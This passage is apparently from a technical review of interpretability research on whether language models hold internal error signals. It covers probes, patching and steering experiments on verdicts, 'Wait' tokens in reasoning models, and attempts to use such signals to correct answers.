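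This probe learned to predict the model's verdict rather than whether the answer was right. Its score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. When the model was going to judge a wrong answer correct, the newline state usually indicated the same judgement, rather than containing an accurate one that the verdict failed to reflect.

### Predicting which corrections succeed

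A stored evaluation might also contain information about whether the model can repair the error. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe on the newline state predicted, with an AUROC of 0.614, which new answers would be right. The model's stated confidence, log-probabilities and strength of verdict together reached 0.475, no better than chance.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model represents whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. For trivia, the evidence is fairly weak. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers scored 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer was right, although they do not say whether it used the same 856 cases. They also controlled for how reliably the model answered each question across repeated samples, but they do not report this control separately for the wrong answers that the model changed.

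Qwen 2.5 7B gave a similar result on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.679 for the probe and 0.575 for the other measures. The probe did much better on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It reached 0.862 on wrong answers that Gemma changed. But a probe trained on trivia scored only 0.547 on MNLI, and one trained on MNLI scored 0.477 on trivia. If the newline contains a signal that an error can be repaired, the signal seems to differ from task to task.

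### Restoring the state after the answer

To find out whether the model uses the newline state when it gives its verdict, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on 1,000 trivia questions. They measured error detection by d′, a standard measure of how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case:

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If the model endorses right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is 0. Unlike the share of errors detected, d′ doesn't rise just because the model outputs N more often.

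The researchers first replaced the answer's tokens with averages at the input, as they had in the study of stated confidence. The question stayed intact, but the model could no longer tell which answer it was supposed to verify. Gemma's d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09, so it could barely detect errors.

Next, they ran the model on the intact prompt and saved its hidden states. They inserted these states into the corrupted run one at a time, each at a single token and layer, and let the model continue to its verdict. The table gives the highest d′ for each token, with the layer in brackets.

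| State that the researchers restored | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the answer intact | 1.17 | 1.44 |
| None, with the answer corrupted | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Last token of the answer | 1.23 (15) | 1.19 (10) |
| Newline after the answer | 0.89 (30) | 1.25 (15) |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 (35) | 1.45 (19) |

Restoring the newline state in Gemma recovered (0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09), or about 74 per cent, of the lost detection. The answer itself was still corrupted, so the information that distinguished right answers from wrong ones must have come from the newline state rather than from the answer.

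The other two tokens help show how the information moves. Restoring the last answer token worked best at layer 15, where the state probably contains the answer itself, since many answers were only one to three tokens long. Restoring the last prompt token worked best at layer 35, but the model produces its verdict from this token, so a late state there may already contain the verdict. The newline comes between these two tokens in the text, and restoring it worked best at a layer between 15 and 35.

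Restoring the token after the newline had no effect in either model. In Gemma, restoring a token further into the request had no effect either. Yet probes could predict the verdict from both tokens, which shows that a probe can find information that does not change the model's behaviour when restored.

In Qwen, corrupting the answer lowered d′ only to 0.83, more than half its original value. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model could gauge the question's difficulty from the question alone, well enough to detect some errors. Much of the error detection measured by d′ in this smaller model may therefore not involve judging the particular answer.

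It is also uncertain whether the restored newline state carries a judgement. The researchers restored it from a run with the same question and answer, so it could have brought back the answer's content, which the model then evaluated again at later tokens. The swaps between different questions largely ruled this out for stated confidence, but the study of error detection included no such swap. The probe makes it likely that the state also contains a judgement, but does not show whether the model used that judgement or the answer's content after the state was restored.

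### Removing the state after the answer

The ablation tests started with an intact prompt and replaced a state with its average over 200 other questions. These questions were split equally among right answers endorsed, right answers rejected, wrong answers endorsed and wrong answers rejected, so the average was not biased towards either verdict.

Replacing the newline state alone had almost no effect. In Gemma, it never changed d′ by more than 0.062 at any layer. Replacing the state at the last answer token did much more damage, lowering d′ to −0.21 at layer 22. By layer 30 this replacement did no harm, apparently because the tokens that produce the verdict had already received the information used to produce it.

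Kumaran and colleagues saw the newline's contribution when they replaced its state together with that of the last answer token. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 when they replaced only the last answer token and 0.31 when they replaced both. At layer 28, the figures were 1.05 and 0.58. Qwen showed the same pattern at layer 15, where the figures were 0.93 and 0.45.

As with the OR gate in the discussion of necessity, the verdict can draw on either the newline or the last answer token, so removing the newline does not impair the verdict while the answer token is available. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the two tokens carry the evaluation redundantly. The results also fit a mixture of stored and fresh evaluation, in which the newline supplies a stored judgement and the answer token supplies the text for a new one. Removing the last answer token's state cannot distinguish between the two explanations,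 because it removes both the answer and any judgement of it.

Two further features of the test make the null result for the newline hard to interpret. First, the researchers replaced the state at only one layer at a time. If they replaced it at layer 20, the newline could attend to the answer again at layer 21 and rebuild part of what it had lost. Second, removing both states caused extra harm only at layers 25 to 29. By layer 30, where restoring the newline worked best in the corrupted run, Gemma could do without both states, presumably because other tokens had already received the information. The newline state is therefore sufficient for much of the error detection when the answer is missing, but the model does not depend on it in an ordinary run.

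### The verdict and the revised answer

Kumaran and colleagues measured how all these interventions affected the verdict, and the appendices give the outcomes for both models as d′ and the difference between the log-probabilities of Y and N. They did not report what happened to the answer in the third phase after they changed a state in the second. They showed that the newline can influence whether a model calls its answer wrong, but not that it can make the model replace that answer.

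The link from verdict to revision is strong, since the model changed 97 per cent of the answers it had rejected. But the third prompt displays the verdict as text, and a model that reads "You said: N" below its answer has an obvious reason to give a different one, whatever its hidden states contain. Reversing the displayed letter would have tested this. If the model then kept answers it had rejected and changed answers it had endorsed, the written verdict would be the main cause of the revisions. The stored state could still be the original cause, but it would influence the revision through a word that the model had to be asked to write.

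The evidence for a role in correcting errors is even weaker. The newline state predicted successful corrections, but no experiment tested whether changing that state affects a correction's chance of success.

### An evaluation of text shown again

In the second phase, the model reads its answer in a new prompt, after the words "Your answer:". The newline state therefore comes from reading a supplied question and answer. Because it arises before the request to verify them, it is a stored evaluation, but it was not stored when the model first produced the answer.

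This matters because different text preceded the answer the first time, as the appendices show. In the study of error detection, the first prompt begins by telling the model to answer and then rate its confidence, while the verification prompt begins with the question. In the study of stated confidence, the rating instructions came before the question when the model first answered, but after the answer when the researchers measured the newline state. The original states may well have contained a similar evaluation, but neither study measured them. Even if they contained one, the prompt had already told the model that it would have to assess its answer.

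The model also evaluates answers it did not write. For 1,929 of the trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o produce wrong answers and presented them to Gemma as "The candidate's answer". Gemma endorsed 31 per cent of the plausible answers, 11 per cent of those related to the topic but clearly wrong, and 2 per cent of those from an unrelated subject. It endorsed 59 per cent of its own wrong answers to the same questions. A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers also predicted its verdicts on GPT-4o's clearly wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.84. The evaluation at the newline therefore seems to be about how well an answer fits the question, regardless of who wrote it.

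Gemma's own errors were probably harder to detect because they were the wrong answers it found most plausible. Changing the label from "Your answer" to "The candidate's answer" may also have made the model less likely to accept an answer, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use such a signal partway through a chain of thought to decide when to backtrack, but their experiments do not test this. Magistral, the only reasoning model in the three studies, rated its confidence in a finished answer. Nobody measured whether the state at the newline would have made it reconsider.

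## The direction that makes reasoning models say "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" in the middle of a calculation and go back over a step unprompted. An error signal might cause this. But the model could also be responding to uncertainty, which can be high even when its work is correct, or following a habit learned from training text in which "Wait" is common.

Many of the experiments on this question use distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made these by fine-tuning smaller open-weight models on reasoning that R1 had generated.

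### Reasoning with one altered number

In a weekend project, a researcher looked for an error signal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The researcher cut each solution off about halfway through, where the model was about to begin a new step, and made a copy with the last number changed. The researcher then compared the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) of "Wait", "But", "Actually" and similar words as the next word in each version.

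The researcher kept 21,000 of about 49,000 pairs, those in which the altered number raised these logits by more than 3 on average. If the other logits stay the same, a rise of 3 multiplies a word's odds by about 20, so the probability of "Wait" might go from 0.1 to 2 per cent. So a pair could pass the filter even if the model would still rarely write "Wait".

The researcher then patched states from the altered text into the run on the original text, one layer at a time. Many layers contributed, but patching layer 20 transferred most of the effect. At this layer, the researcher computed a direction:

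d = average state with the altered number − average state with the original number

Patching only the part of the state that lies along d still transferred most of the effect. To see how d affected the model's writing, the researcher fixed the state's component along it at a chosen value c. If u is d scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h + (c − h·u)u

When c was at a level typical of the altered texts, the model began to correct reasoning that contained no mistake. At a level typical of the original texts, it left real mistakes uncorrected, including a claim that the capital of France is Tokyo.

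The component along d was higher at the altered number than at the original one, several tokens before a correction could begin. It was also high at some mistakes the model made on its own. "Wait" followed many of these, but the highest value the researcher found was at a clear error that the model never corrected. If d simply represented a decision to reconsider, a correction should have followed there.

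The researcher suggests that later layers may hold a correction back until the text reaches a suitable break. The signal and the break would then act as an AND gate, with the model correcting itself only when both are present. Pushing the component beyond its usual range made the model interrupt itself mid-sentence, which fits this idea.

### Whether the direction only promotes the word

Directions that raise the probability of "Wait" can be unrelated to errors. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) broke down the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B into 32,768 features and picked out the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" at the next token. Amplifying these features often made the model write "WaitWait" repeatedly, and suppressing them removed the word. The researchers' best guess is that such features contribute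 to producing the word itself. Some of the 50 features that most lowered its probability made the model start again or express uncertainty when amplified. The printed examples all come from one prompt, about three primes that add up to 100.

The direction d also points partly towards the output for "Wait" and "But". To find out how much this mattered, the weekend project separated its direct effect from its indirect effect. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the logit of "Wait" is the product w·h, where h is the last hidden state and w is a fixed list of weights for that word. Because each layer adds to the state, a change Δ at layer 20 affects the logit in two ways:

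change in logit = w·Δ + w·(change in what the later layers add)

The first term is the direct effect, which would remain if the later layers' outputs didn't change. The second is the indirect effect, which depends on how those layers respond to the change. The indirect effect was larger, so d does more than add to the score for "Wait". In the Tokyo example, lowering the component also removed the whole correction. If d affected only the word "Wait", the model should still have been able to begin the correction with another word.

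However, later layers could respond in the same way to a general tendency to reconsider. The filter makes this hard to rule out because it kept only pairs in which the altered number had made a correction more likely. The average difference between the two texts therefore reflects both the presence of an error and readiness to correct it. Measuring d on the 28,000 discarded pairs would have been a useful test, since high values at those errors too would support treating it as an error signal.

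An arbitrary change also tends to produce a number that the model did not expect, so d may partly represent surprise. The model's own mistakes are better evidence, but the researcher found them by looking where d was high. The project gives no measure of d's recall (how often it is high at errors) or precision (how often a high value marks an error). The project was also short and exploratory, with only a handful of examples of free writing. The stored account requires that activity at the wrong number caused the later correction. The interventions on free writing do not show this, because they covered the whole chain of thought.

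### A direction already present in the base model

A direction can cause backtracking even if nobody used errors to find it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, had GPT-4o mark the places where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B abandoned a line of reasoning or tried another approach. To get the direction, they subtracted the model's average state from its average state shortly before these places. The direction worked best when they computed it at layer 10 from states 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking. This span usually included the start of the preceding sentence.

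Ward and colleagues also ran the same texts through Llama 3.1 8B, the base model DeepSeek had used to make the distilled one, and computed a direction from its states. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither made the base model backtrack. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the distilled model to respond in a new way to something the base model already represented.

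The base model's direction had no strong component along the output for "wait" or "but", so it did not work by promoting those words directly. Directions from later layers did promote them but were less effective for steering. What the layer-10 direction represents is still unclear. A sentence such as "So the answer is 12" might precede backtracking because it states a conclusion to check, whether or not 12 is right.

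The direction worked poorly as a probe for backtracking. Ward and colleagues found that it was active through much of the text, including places where no backtracking followed, and that the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. They suggest that it is one of several signals the model combines. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports a clearer separation between states just before a word like "wait" and states at the same punctuation marks where no reflection followed, even in a pretrained model that rarely wrote such words. But the comparison did not match the texts for errors or difficulty, so it does not show what distinguishes the states.

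Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, although less than the backtracking direction did, and the text seemed to remain coherent. Some of the corrections the weekend project produced by raising d could therefore be a response to any disturbance. That would not so easily explain why lowering d had the opposite effect.

### Learning when to reconsider

If the base model already has the relevant representation, a reasoning model may mainly have learned when to use it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 types according to that model's hidden states, and trained a steering vector for each type in the base model. The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token,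 they used the reasoning model's hidden state to select one of the vectors and steered the base model with it.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, this closed about 76 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model. The gain depended on timing. When the researchers steered at random positions, the share of the gap closed fell from about 77 per cent to −8 per cent in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and to 28 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter one. For distilled models, the full method closed only 11 per cent of the gap on average, and almost none of it for the Llama model that Ward and colleagues studied. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning mostly teaches when to use existing ones. Ward and colleagues' failure to make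 the base Llama backtrack is consistent with this conclusion.

An error signal could help determine the timing, but Venhoff and colleagues did not look for one. Their result is also limited evidence about "Wait" in particular, because the largest model in their reinforcement-learning group, Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, hardly uses the word. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, found it four times in about 2.4 million tokens, although training had raised the model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent.

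### A habit that responds to errors

Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait" through the training of many models. It stayed almost absent in 17 of 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from a model without it, but 13 of 14 models that learned to reason by fine-tuning on written examples picked it up. In OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during the stage that added such examples. Models therefore learn the word itself largely from training text.

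A model that says "wait" out of habit may still say it more often after an error. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 correct solution steps, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Here d′ is calculated as it was for Gemma's verdicts, with "wait" in place of a verdict.

| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | d′ |
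|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

Reinforcement learning made the word a better sign of an error, but the model also used it more often when nothing was wrong. Most uses may still follow correct work. If one passage in twenty contained an error, the probability of an error given "wait" would be

(0.05 × 0.737) / (0.05 × 0.737 + 0.95 × 0.254) ≈ 0.13

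The one-in-twenty figure is an illustration, and the true rate depends on the model and the problems. The test shows that something about an error makes "wait" more likely, but not whether the model detected the error when it read the wrong number or only when it began the next sentence.

### Uncertainty before a reflection

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, argue that uncertainty is the main trigger of reflection. They divided the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K into steps and labelled a step as a reflection if it contained phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check". The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities was 0.734 in the step just before a reflection, compared with 0.599 before other steps. The difference is modest, at 0.38 standard deviations. The comparison also pools easy and hard questions, and a hard question could raise both entropy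 and the number of reflections without one causing the other.

Yan and colleagues also computed a direction for reflection and used the states' components along it, across many layers, to predict whether the final answer was right. The AUROC was 0.85 for one distilled model, 0.77 for another and only 0.56 for QwQ-32B. These states came from the end of the reasoning, after all reflection had finished, so the results are weak evidence about what started it.

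In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence from the full-sized R1. They trained a probe to predict, throughout the model's reasoning, which option it would finally choose on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe gave one option a probability of at least 90 per cent from start to finish. R1 reconsidered in 1.5 per cent of the steps in these responses and in 3.3 per cent of the steps in the others. It therefore reconsidered more often when the answer was less settled, but still did so sometimes when the answer seemed certain.

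If a change in the expected answer caused the model to reconsider, the change should come first. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as frequent in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's prediction as in other stretches. The pattern did not hold on harder science questions, and in GPT-OSS 120B, another reasoning model, reconsideration tended to come before the change. The results also depended on how Boppana and colleagues defined a large change and how many steps they allowed. In some cases, writing out a reconsideration may instead cause the change in the model's expected answer.

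Uncertainty and error are hard to separate in these comparisons because models are more often uncertain when they are wrong. Comparing confident but wrong reasoning with hesitant but correct reasoning would help distinguish them. An error signal should be higher in the first, and an uncertainty signal should be higher in the second. The weekend project's d is the best candidate for an error signal because each pair of texts differed in only one number, but nobody has measured it on such cases. Ward and colleagues' direction is better described as a cause of reconsidering, and Yan and colleagues' direction may combine uncertainty with a tendency to reflect.

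### Recovering without writing "Wait"

A reasoning model can also recover from an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of three distilled R1 models on GSM8K. In 55 to 78 per cent of cases, the reasoning ended in a wrong result but the final answer was right. The models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6 per cent of cases.

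The models recovered from their own mistakes much less often. In the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, 17.5 per cent of the unaltered solutions had faulty reasoning, and only about a ninth of those reached the right answer. Silver and colleagues' warning that inserted errors may be unusually easy to correct applies here, as it does to the weekend project and to OLMo-3's response to errors.

Phan and colleagues averaged the hidden states over correct final answers that followed wrong reasoning, then subtracted the average for correct answers that followed sound reasoning to get a direction. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this direction promoted the word "Wait" most. In Qwen3 4B, the most promoted words included "wrongly" and "Nope". Steering along the direction made the models identify about 5 percentage points more of the faulty solutions on a set of olympiad-level problems, and steering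 the other way made them identify fewer. Steering along it also made Qwen3 somewhat more likely to find fault with correct solutions.

The direction therefore affects error detection, but it may not have caused the original recoveries. The states came from answers that the model was already getting right and that contradicted the reasoning before them. A signal that the answer conflicts with earlier reasoning would produce the same average difference, and it could arise only after the model had worked out the right answer afresh.

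### Reflections that leave the answer unchanged

Most reflection after a first answer confirms it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, including the distilled Qwen model from the weekend project. They marked every point at which a model reached a possible answer and compared each answer with the next. In over 90 per cent of cases, the model either kept a correct answer or repeated the same wrong one. The share of cases in which a wrong answer became right was mostly below 2 per cent. The text after the first answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy.

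These figures do not show that the models overlooked nearly every error, because when the first answer is right, a reflection can only confirm it or replace it with a wrong one. The method also misses cases where a model writes "Wait" and corrects a slip before it has reached any answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly distinguishes uses of the word before the probability of the answer jumps, when models tend to explore or revise, from uses after the jump, when they tend to double-check. An error signal might matter for the earlier uses even if the later ones are mostly routine.

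In models that rarely reflect, shifts in strategy do not seem to help either. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models by reinforcement learning and examined more than a million of their responses. About 6.3 per cent contained a shift in strategy, and these responses were generally less accurate than the rest. Harder problems may cause both the shifts and the failures. But the shifts did not reliably help even when the model was uncertain, whereas accuracy in such cases did improve when the researchers added a cue to reconsider.

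Changing how much a model reflects on the same questions avoids the problem of difficulty. When Yan and colleagues steered three reasoning models away from reflecting, the responses became 21 to 49 per cent shorter. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points on GSM8K and by 0.3 to 3.8 points on the harder MATH-500, so some of the suppressed reflections were useful, particularly on harder problems, but many were not. Steering against a probe's error direction is not an easy way to add useful corrections, since it raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

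## Error signals that predict wrong reasoning but do not repair it

The strongest case against a causal role comes from experiments in which researchers could detect faulty reasoning from a model's hidden states but could not use that signal to correct the reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues tried four ways of using such a signal, and none reliably raised accuracy. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

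### Detecting faulty solutions

Yuan and colleagues had nine models each solve 100 problems from MATH-500 and fitted a linear probe to the state at the last token of each solution. The probe's AUROC for wrong answers ranged from 0.669 in Qwen2.5 7B to 0.977 in Qwen2.5 72B, and was above 0.9 in five of the nine. The headline figure of 0.95 is for Qwen2.5 3B. On 200 new problems, the AUROC for five of the models was between 0.724 and 0.956. It fell from 0.918 to 0.724 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, so some of the AUROCs from the first 100 problems are probably too high.

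The models' stated confidence was much less informative than the probe. In one problem, a farmer's cows give 260 litres of milk a day, and Qwen2.5 3B wrongly multiplied by 30 to get the total for a week. It rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe gave a 93 per cent probability of error. The model's ratings averaged 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

A probe of the hidden state at the end of the first step already predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the model has information about its error that it does not express. But the word classifier was not given the problem, while the hidden state can carry information about it, so part of the probe's advantage may come from information about how hard the problem is.

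Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem controls for difficulty. In these comparisons, the wrong solutions had higher average probe scores in four models, though only slightly in Qwen2.5 14B (0.502 against 0.454). Each comparison covered 13 to 24 problems and used scores for whole solutions, so it does not show that the first-step signal reflects the particular solution rather than the problem's difficulty.

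The gap also depends on how good the text classifier is. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied long solutions by two Qwen3 reasoning models. Their text classifier used eleven features, such as how often the model checked its work and where the answer appeared. It scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, compared with 0.81 for the hidden-state probe on both. These scores are for whole solutions, so they do not contradict the first-step result, but they make it less likely that hidden-state probes have a large advantage.

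Subhnil and colleagues also restarted wrong solutions from many points and counted how often the continuations succeeded. Some solutions remained recoverable throughout, while others became unrecoverable at a particular step. In the larger model, the probe classified 47 per cent of the recoverable solutions as probably right, and 81 per cent of those that became unrecoverable. No single probe located the step where recovery failed better than a rule based only on the solution's length. A probe like this can indicate that an answer is wrong without indicating where the reasoning failed, and that location would be needed to repair it.

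### Four ways of using the signal

Yuan and colleagues ran their interventions on Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. In the first, they steered against the probe's direction:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary ablation of the probe's direction, while α = 8 reverses the state's component along that direction and makes it seven times as large. The table gives accuracy in per cent for all four interventions. The baselines differ because the tests used different sets of problems.

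| Test | Condition | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | None | 53 | 60 |
| Steering | Against the error direction, five strengths | 47 to 56 | 60 to 64 |
| Choosing among 12 solutions | At random | 56 | 72 |
| Choosing among 12 solutions | Lowest probe score | 62 | 70 |
| Choosing among 12 solutions | Most common answer | 75 | 75 |
| Choosing among 12 solutions | At least one is right | 88 | 91 |
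| Retrying | None | 60 | 70 |
| Retrying | Every answer | 57 | 67 |
| Retrying | Only the wrong answers | 61 | 71 |
| Patching | None | 65 | 33 |
| Patching | State from a correct solution | 35 | 33 |
| Patching | Equal blend of both states | 0 | 7 |
| Patching | Error direction subtracted, α = 0.5 | 65 | 47 |

Steering made little difference, except that the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. Yuan and colleagues fitted the probe to standardised states, in which every number has the same spread, but their steering formula applies the probe's weights to the ordinary states. Unless they converted the weights first, they steered in a different direction from the one the probe reads.

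Using the probe to choose among finished solutions tests how well it ranks several solutions to one problem, without changing any hidden state. The probe did much worse at this than taking the most common answer. Orgad and colleagues' probe was more useful for choosing among trivia answers. Poor ranking limits the probe's usefulness as a tool but is not evidence about what the signal does inside the model.

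The researchers retried answers by asking the model to review its solution and correct any errors. When they retried only the answers they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by one percentage point. Since no right answers were retried, the share of wrong answers repaired was 2.5 per cent (0.01/0.40) for the smaller model and 3.3 per cent (0.01/0.30) for the larger, even with perfect information about which answers needed repair.

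Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found a similar imbalance in Gemma 2 2B. They used a probe to flag additions in the model's worked solutions that were probably wrong, then asked the model to redo each one. Of the additions it redid, 178 were wrong and 22 were right. The model corrected at most 11.8 per cent of the wrong ones, and with most wordings of the request it kept all the right ones. Other probes could usually read the first digit of the correct sum just before the model wrote its result, even when that result was wrong.

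Yuan and colleagues regard patching as their strongest test. They chose problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, took hidden states from a correct solution, and put them into a new attempt. This lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65 to 35 per cent. The patch also brings over the other solution's wording and intermediate numbers, which may not fit the new text. An equal blend of the two attempts' states lowered accuracy to zero, perhaps because a state halfway between two solutions is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. An intervention that makes the output incoherent disrupts so much that it is weak evidence about any one signal in the state.

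Subtracting the error direction in the patching test raised the larger model's accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent. The paper does not explain this increase. All the percentages for that model are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, in which case it solved two more problems than before.

### A small model trained to backtrack

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, chose a task that gives the model an explicit way to abandon a mistake. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle from the television game Countdown, in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. The model can reach the target with 10 × 50 − 75, but multiplying 6 by 75 to get 450 can lead to a dead end. When the model abandons a branch of its search, it writes the token BACK and restores an earlier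 set of numbers. The model solved about 71 per cent of the puzzles.

Early in the search, probes already predicted whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end, though by then the text itself often shows whether the search has reached the target. The puzzle also let the researchers label every intermediate position exactly, by whether the target was still reachable without going back.

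Nwadike and colleagues then looked for a direction that would improve the search. They tried the probes' weights, the difference between average states, and a vector optimised to make the correct final answer more probable. On 256 puzzles, the best results for attention heads were 5 answers corrected and 4 spoiled with the difference between averages, and 5 corrected and 3 spoiled with the optimised vector. Steering all 22 heads along the probes' weights corrected 3 answers and spoiled 7. They found no consistent improvement across 236 combinations of settings.

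The optimised vector is an incomplete test because the researchers kept the model's original search fixed while optimising it and measured only the probability of the correct final expression. If the search had failed, they were therefore training the vector to produce the right expression after a failed search rather than to change the search, although the model did search again in the later test.

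Steering changed how often the model wrote BACK, how long it searched, and whether its final expression was well formed. Nwadike and colleagues accept that the interventions had causal effects, though these varied between settings and formed no pattern of better reasoning. They counted the puzzles in which the model backtracked more or less often, but did not measure whether the additional BACK tokens came at dead ends. An error signal that triggers corrections should increase backtracking mainly at dead ends, so the count alone cannot show whether the signal plays this role.

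On a similar puzzle, steering a correctness signal did control whether a model kept searching. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5 3B by reinforcement learning until it marked each attempt as either "this works" or, when the target was 28, "not 28". Adding a probe's direction to the hidden states could reverse the verdict whether or not the attempt was correct. The model tries another combination after a negative verdict, so adding the direction could trigger another attempt without supplying the solution.

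The researchers give examples of this steering but no success rates. The probe had also learned to predict the words "this" and "not", so steering along its direction may partly make those words more likely. The attention heads are better evidence about the mechanism. Disabling as few as three heads that attend to the target number in the prompt stopped the model from recognising correct solutions. The model therefore seems to check a solution by comparing its result with the target, which looks more like a fresh evaluation than the retrieval of a stored one.

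### Steering before there is an answer

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete failure to correct errors. The researchers tested seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. Their probes were fairly weak, with AUROCs of 0.583 to 0.726, and output probabilities predicted errors better than the probes did in the five largest models. They steered each model at six strengths, and no wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

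The steering was applied before the model had written any part of its answer, so the model had nothing to retract and the experiment does not test self-correction. The steering direction came from the difference between right and wrong answers to many questions. It might carry a general sign that an error is likely, but it could not supply the correct answer to a particular question, such as "Canberra" when the model is about to write "Sydney".

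A result of exactly zero is also suspicious. Roy and colleagues report that it stayed at zero even when they sampled answers with some randomness, although second attempts alone should then have corrected a few wrong answers. The steering or the scoring may have been faulty. Roy and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the signal has no causal role or the intervention was badly calibrated.

### Reasoning that continues after a right answer

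Reasoning models that keep working when they could stop provide further evidence that models fail to use their error signals. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied five distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B, which often reach several answers within one chain of thought. The researchers split each chain at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", then probed the final-layer state at the end of each piece to predict whether its answer was right. The AUROC was mostly above 0.7, and it exceeded 0.9 for the largest distilled Qwen model on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition.

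The probe could partly predict whether an answer would be correct before the model gave it. In the distilled Llama 8B, it classified 79 per cent of answers correctly from the end of a piece of reasoning, and about 65 per cent from a tenth of the way through.

Zhang and colleagues then stopped this model at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85 per cent likely to be right. The model wrote 24 per cent fewer tokens, and its accuracy on the MATH problems was 88.2 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent when it continued to the end. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but do not use this information efficiently.

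Continuing to reason after a right answer is a different problem from failing to recheck a wrong one. A model might recheck almost every answer and still recheck its wrong answers more often. The stopping test doesn't compare how often the model rechecks right and wrong answers, and the researchers did not alter any hidden states.

The method doesn't rule out that the model uses the signal. The probe read the final layer just before the next piece might begin with "wait", and that layer determines the probability of the next word. If the model writes "wait" more often after a wrong answer, the probe may be detecting that the model is about to reconsider. The distilled Llama encoded correctness better than an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which would make sense if learning when to write "wait" had strengthened the signal.

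### Why failed repair does not rule out a trigger

An error signal could prompt a model to reconsider its answer without leading it to the right one. Most of these experiments measured whether the answer became right, not whether the model began to reconsider it, so a failure to repair the answer doesn't show that the signal had no effect. Steering has made models begin to reconsider, both for factual answers and in reasoning models that write "Wait".

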